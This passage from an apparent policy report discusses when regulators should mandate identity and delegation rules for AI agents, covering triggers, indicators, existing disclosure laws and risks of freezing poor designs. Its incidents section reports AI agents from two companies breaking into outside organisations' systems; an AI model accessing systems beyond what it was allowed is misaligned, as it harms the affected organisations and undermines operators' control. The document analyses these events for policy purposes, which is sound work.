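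Regulators can review rules on a schedule instead of waiting for an indicator to cross a threshold. In a 2010 paper, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen used the term "planned adaptation" for regulators committing in advance to gather evidence and revisit their rules. US law, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air quality standards every five years, but the agency has often missed that deadline.

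The wait between reviews also adds to the lead time. Suppose a regulator reviews agent protocols every six months, and adoption reaches 20 per cent just after a review. By the next review, adoption will be 33 per cent. A rule that takes another year will arrive when adoption is 67 per cent, well after the window has closed.

The best arrangement is probably a mixture of an automatic trigger and the regulator's judgment. Reaching the threshold would start the 60-day period, but the regulator could still refuse to impose mandatory rules if, for example, a single company's product launch had distorted the figures. A yearly review would catch changes that nobody thought to measure.

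### Do incidents come in time?

Governments often act after something goes wrong, and two incidents in 2026 tested how quickly an incident can be traced to an operator. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

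Identifying the operator took about a week in one case and perhaps three months in the other. Even three months isn't disastrous, because if the odds of adoption double every six months, adoption rises from 20 to 26 per cent in that time. But both operators were large companies that investigated their own agents and published the results. A small operator that kept quiet might have stayed anonymous.

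The bigger problem is that incidents have little to do with lock-in. A break-in can happen whether 2 per cent or 80 per cent of websites depend on a credential. These two incidents also offer little guidance on what a rule on bookings should contain, because an agent that breaks into a system doesn't need to sign its requests, and requiring proof of delegation wouldn't stop it.

Incidents don't reliably produce fast laws either. In 2024, Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several New York state lawmakers. Two of them introduced a bill requiring AI platforms to warn users that answers may be inaccurate. The legislature passed it almost unanimously in 2026, but WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November. She called it inflexible and raised possible constitutional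 problems. There was still no rule two years after the incident, which is long enough for adoption to rise from 6 to 50 per cent in the six-month column.

An incident is still a good reason to hold the next review early. It may also create political support for a rule that a regulator has already drafted.

### Combining indicators

A single number is easy to misread, so a regulator could base the trigger on several indicators. Five candidates discussed earlier are websites that refuse unsigned agents, CDNs' default settings for new customers, contracts that name one identity scheme, servers that reject unknown MCP extensions, and calls that still use old MCP versions.

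Suppose each indicator has a 70 per cent chance of giving a warning when the window is closing and a 10 per cent chance of giving a false one when it isn't. Suppose also that the indicators are independent, that closure is 20 per cent likely, and that the costs are again 1 for acting early and 4 for acting late:

| Warnings needed to act | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a real closure | Expected cost |
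|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| At least two | 8% | 97% | 0.09 |
| At least three | 1% | 84% | 0.14 |
| All five | Almost zero | 17% | 0.67 |

Two warnings work best here. Requiring all five sounds careful, but it would miss most real closures.

Real indicators aren't independent. If a large CDN starts blocking unsigned agents on new accounts, more websites will refuse them a few months later, and buyers may then write the CDN's preferred scheme into contracts. Because one decision could set off three warnings, the regulator should require the two warnings to come from different causes, such as CDNs changing their defaults and MCP servers failing to accept new extensions.

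### How companies could game the trigger

A company that doesn't want the rule could stay just below the threshold. When the Commission applied the DMA to Apple, Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, one each for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone version had enough users. The Commission rejected this argument. A CDN could similarly leave its official default at "allow" while advising every new customer to change it to "block". Test agents would detect the blocking, which wouldn't show up in a record of default settings.

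Companies could also learn to recognise the test agents. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. The university should change its agents' addresses and behaviour often, and compare its results with complaints from real operators.

A company might also want to set off the trigger, because an early mandate would bring it customers if its own scheme looks likely to satisfy the new rule. It could register millions of idle agents or pay hotels to adopt its credential. A metric based on how websites handle requests is harder to inflate than a count of registrations, although paying hotels would still work. The rule should therefore never require companies to use whichever scheme scores highest on the metric.

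### What the law requires now

Most laws and bills on AI disclosure are about telling people that they are dealing with a machine, which does little to help a hotel find out who runs an agent.

| Place | Law or bill | What it requires or would require | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, Article 50 | People must know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious | Applies since August 2026 |
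| US | Stealth Bot Prohibition Act | Bots that could burden a website must disclose their identity and purpose | In a House committee in September 2026 |
| US | AI AGENT Act | Providers must register agents that act for consumers on large platforms | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| New York | Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act | Crawlers must give news sites their name, company and purpose | Passed, unsigned in mid-October 2026 |
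| California | Bot disclosure law | Nobody may use a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in sales or elections | In force since 2019 |
| China | Labelling rules | AI-generated files must carry labels, including metadata that names the provider | In force since September 2025 |

No law in force in this table requires an agent to tell a website who operates it. The metadata China requires comes closest, but it is attached to picture and text files, not to booking requests. Bucknall and colleagues note that a Chinese government research institute and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, are developing standards for agents. EU countries must offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. A wallet could one day hold proof that its owner authorised an agent, but nothing yet requires an agent to show that proof.

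California's law lets a person avoid liability by disclosing that a bot is a bot. The California Legislature has considered an amendment, AB 410, that would require bots to disclose this to anyone they interact with. IBTimes UK's *New Law Could Force AI Chatbots To Admit They're Not Human* describes a federal bill, H.R. 7757, that would require chatbots to tell users they are AI. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* covers a New York law that will stop companion chatbots from suggesting to children that they are real people. The federal bill and the New York law protect people whom a chatbot might mislead, so they would do little for a hotel's booking system.

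The two "stealth" bills do cover AI agents by name. New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) provides for penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation, but it protects only news sources, so the Lisbon hotel couldn't use it. The federal bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), covers any website, with penalties of up to $53,000 for each violation. It has two separate prohibitions:

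- using an undisclosed bot in a way that is reasonably likely to damage or burden a website's technical or commercial operation
- intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI

A single room booking burdens nobody, so the reservation agent could probably ignore the disclosure requirement. It is less clear whether the ban on disguise applies, because an agent that works in the employee's own browser looks human without any effort by its developer. A court would have to decide whether the developer intended that.

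Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closest to the rules needed for the Lisbon booking. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that it would create a category of "custodial user agents", whose authority must be limited, documented and revocable. Their providers would register them with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The agents would have to keep real-time records for the user and couldn't delegate to another agent without the user's express permission. The employee's assistant would need her consent before it handed the job to the travel firm.

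But only platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to admit these agents, which excludes nearly every hotel. Goodman also writes that the conditions for the Act to work aren't yet in place, and that nobody is sure even a cooperative provider can fully control its agents. The EU has had trouble enforcing similar rules on access to Apple's and Meta's services.

### Four steps, from mild to strict

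Since a mild rule wastes less if it proves unnecessary, a regulator can adopt it on weaker evidence. In this table, the costs are invented, and the last column applies the decision rule to them:

| Step | Cost if it proves unnecessary | Loss it prevents if the window closes | Act when closure is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 0.05 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Procurement rule | 0.25 | 1.5 | 14% |
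| Required function | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Required protocol | 4 | 5 | 44% |

A reporting duty could start now, requiring the largest CDNs and assistant companies to report their default settings, their monthly MCP calls and the share of calls on old versions. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a Senate measure under which the FTC would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Reports wouldn't delay lock-in, but they would supply much of the data that other steps depend on. The university's tests would still be needed to check the reports.

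Procurement rules apply only to companies that want to sell to the government, and an agency can change them with the next contract. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that government agencies or large companies require verification or certification of critical MCP servers. A buyer would also need the right to recheck each new version after the purchase, because an update can make a safe server harmful. An unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark went through 15 versions and gained users' trust before its developer secretly made it copy emails to an outside server.

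A rule that requires a function specifies what a system must achieve and leaves the method open. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996, for example, required number portability, which meant phone companies had to let customers keep their numbers when they switched to a competitor. Regulators later extended the duty to mobile companies. A similar rule for agents could require that users be able to revoke an agent's authority within ten minutes, or that operators be able to show a hotel what the user approved.

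A required protocol is the easiest rule to check, because a request either follows the standard or doesn't. It would also solve the coordination problem. But it makes mistakes the hardest to correct, so it makes sense only after a format has worked between several companies' products. No format for delegation across companies has met that condition yet.

### Could a mandate freeze a poor design?

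The stealth bills show how easily this could happen. Both specify that a bot should identify itself through its user-agent string, which any program can copy. A New York operator that signed every request under Web Bot Auth but left its company's name out of that string would still be running a stealth crawler under the law. An impostor that copied a well-known name would be breaking the law, but the website couldn't detect it.

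New York's bill would also require disclosing "all uses and purposes" that the content could serve. Martinez and colleagues point out that it may be technically impossible to fit the required information into a user-agent string.

The federal bill would be hard to correct. It lets the FTC sue but doesn't authorise it to write regulations, so the FTC couldn't recognise signatures as a better method. The 17 July draft is also inconsistent on this, because it lets states sue over violations of regulations that the bill gives the FTC no power to issue. A rule that required a function, expired after four years and let a regulator approve new methods would be much safer. It would still influence design, because engineers build what the law requires, but a mistake in it would be easier to fix.

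### Could it favour the biggest companies?

Compliance costs burden small operators most. If registration and audits cost $200,000 a year, an operator with a million bookings pays 20 cents for each, while one with 10,000 pays $20. The AI AGENT Act would require every provider of a custodial agent to join what CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) describes as a federal registry of trusted agents. Independent bodies could certify that agents follow the rules, and certification would give a provider a legal advantage in any dispute. An established company could afford certification long before a newcomer could.

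Exempting small operators helps, as it did with Gmail's rules for bulk senders, but an exemption based only on size would cover some of the operators a hotel most needs to trace. Exempting small transactions would be better. An operator of any size could then skip the proof for a €10 museum ticket but not for a €360 hotel room.

Doing nothing can also favour big companies, because a CDN that turns a newcomer away doesn't have to offer it an appeal, which a law could at least provide.

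### Could it end anonymous access?

This objection is the most serious, because some useful bots, such as the consumer group's price checker, work only if the website doesn't know who sent them. Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*, points out that journalists, security testers and lawyers gathering evidence can have similar reasons for staying hidden.

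A group of 18 civil society organisations wrote to Hochul about the New York bill, arguing that it would harm free expression (Alajaji and Noble, 2026, *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul*). Hochul's veto of the accuracy warnings, which she thought might violate free-speech protections, suggests such arguments can succeed.

Both bills partly protect harmless bots, as their supporters can point out, but the limits are vague. The federal bill covers bots that burden a website's "commercial operation", and a hotel could claim that a price-comparison bot does this by sending guests elsewhere. In New York, a news company could also get a subpoena to identify a suspected violator before suing anyone. Martinez and colleagues found no apparent limit on what the company could do with the name. A publisher could therefore use a subpoena to identify a researcher it never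 intended to sue.

Publishers also have a valid complaint, because a news site that receives millions of requests from ordinary-looking browsers can't tell a search engine from a company that resells its articles. But most of that problem is volume, which anonymous credentials could address.

The law should require identification for bookings but not for reading pages, the same line that a website could draw. Even for a booking, the hotel doesn't need the employee's name straight away. Chan and colleagues suggest that a credential could reveal only that a real person is behind the agent, and an intermediary could release her name if a booking for the wrong week led to a legal claim.
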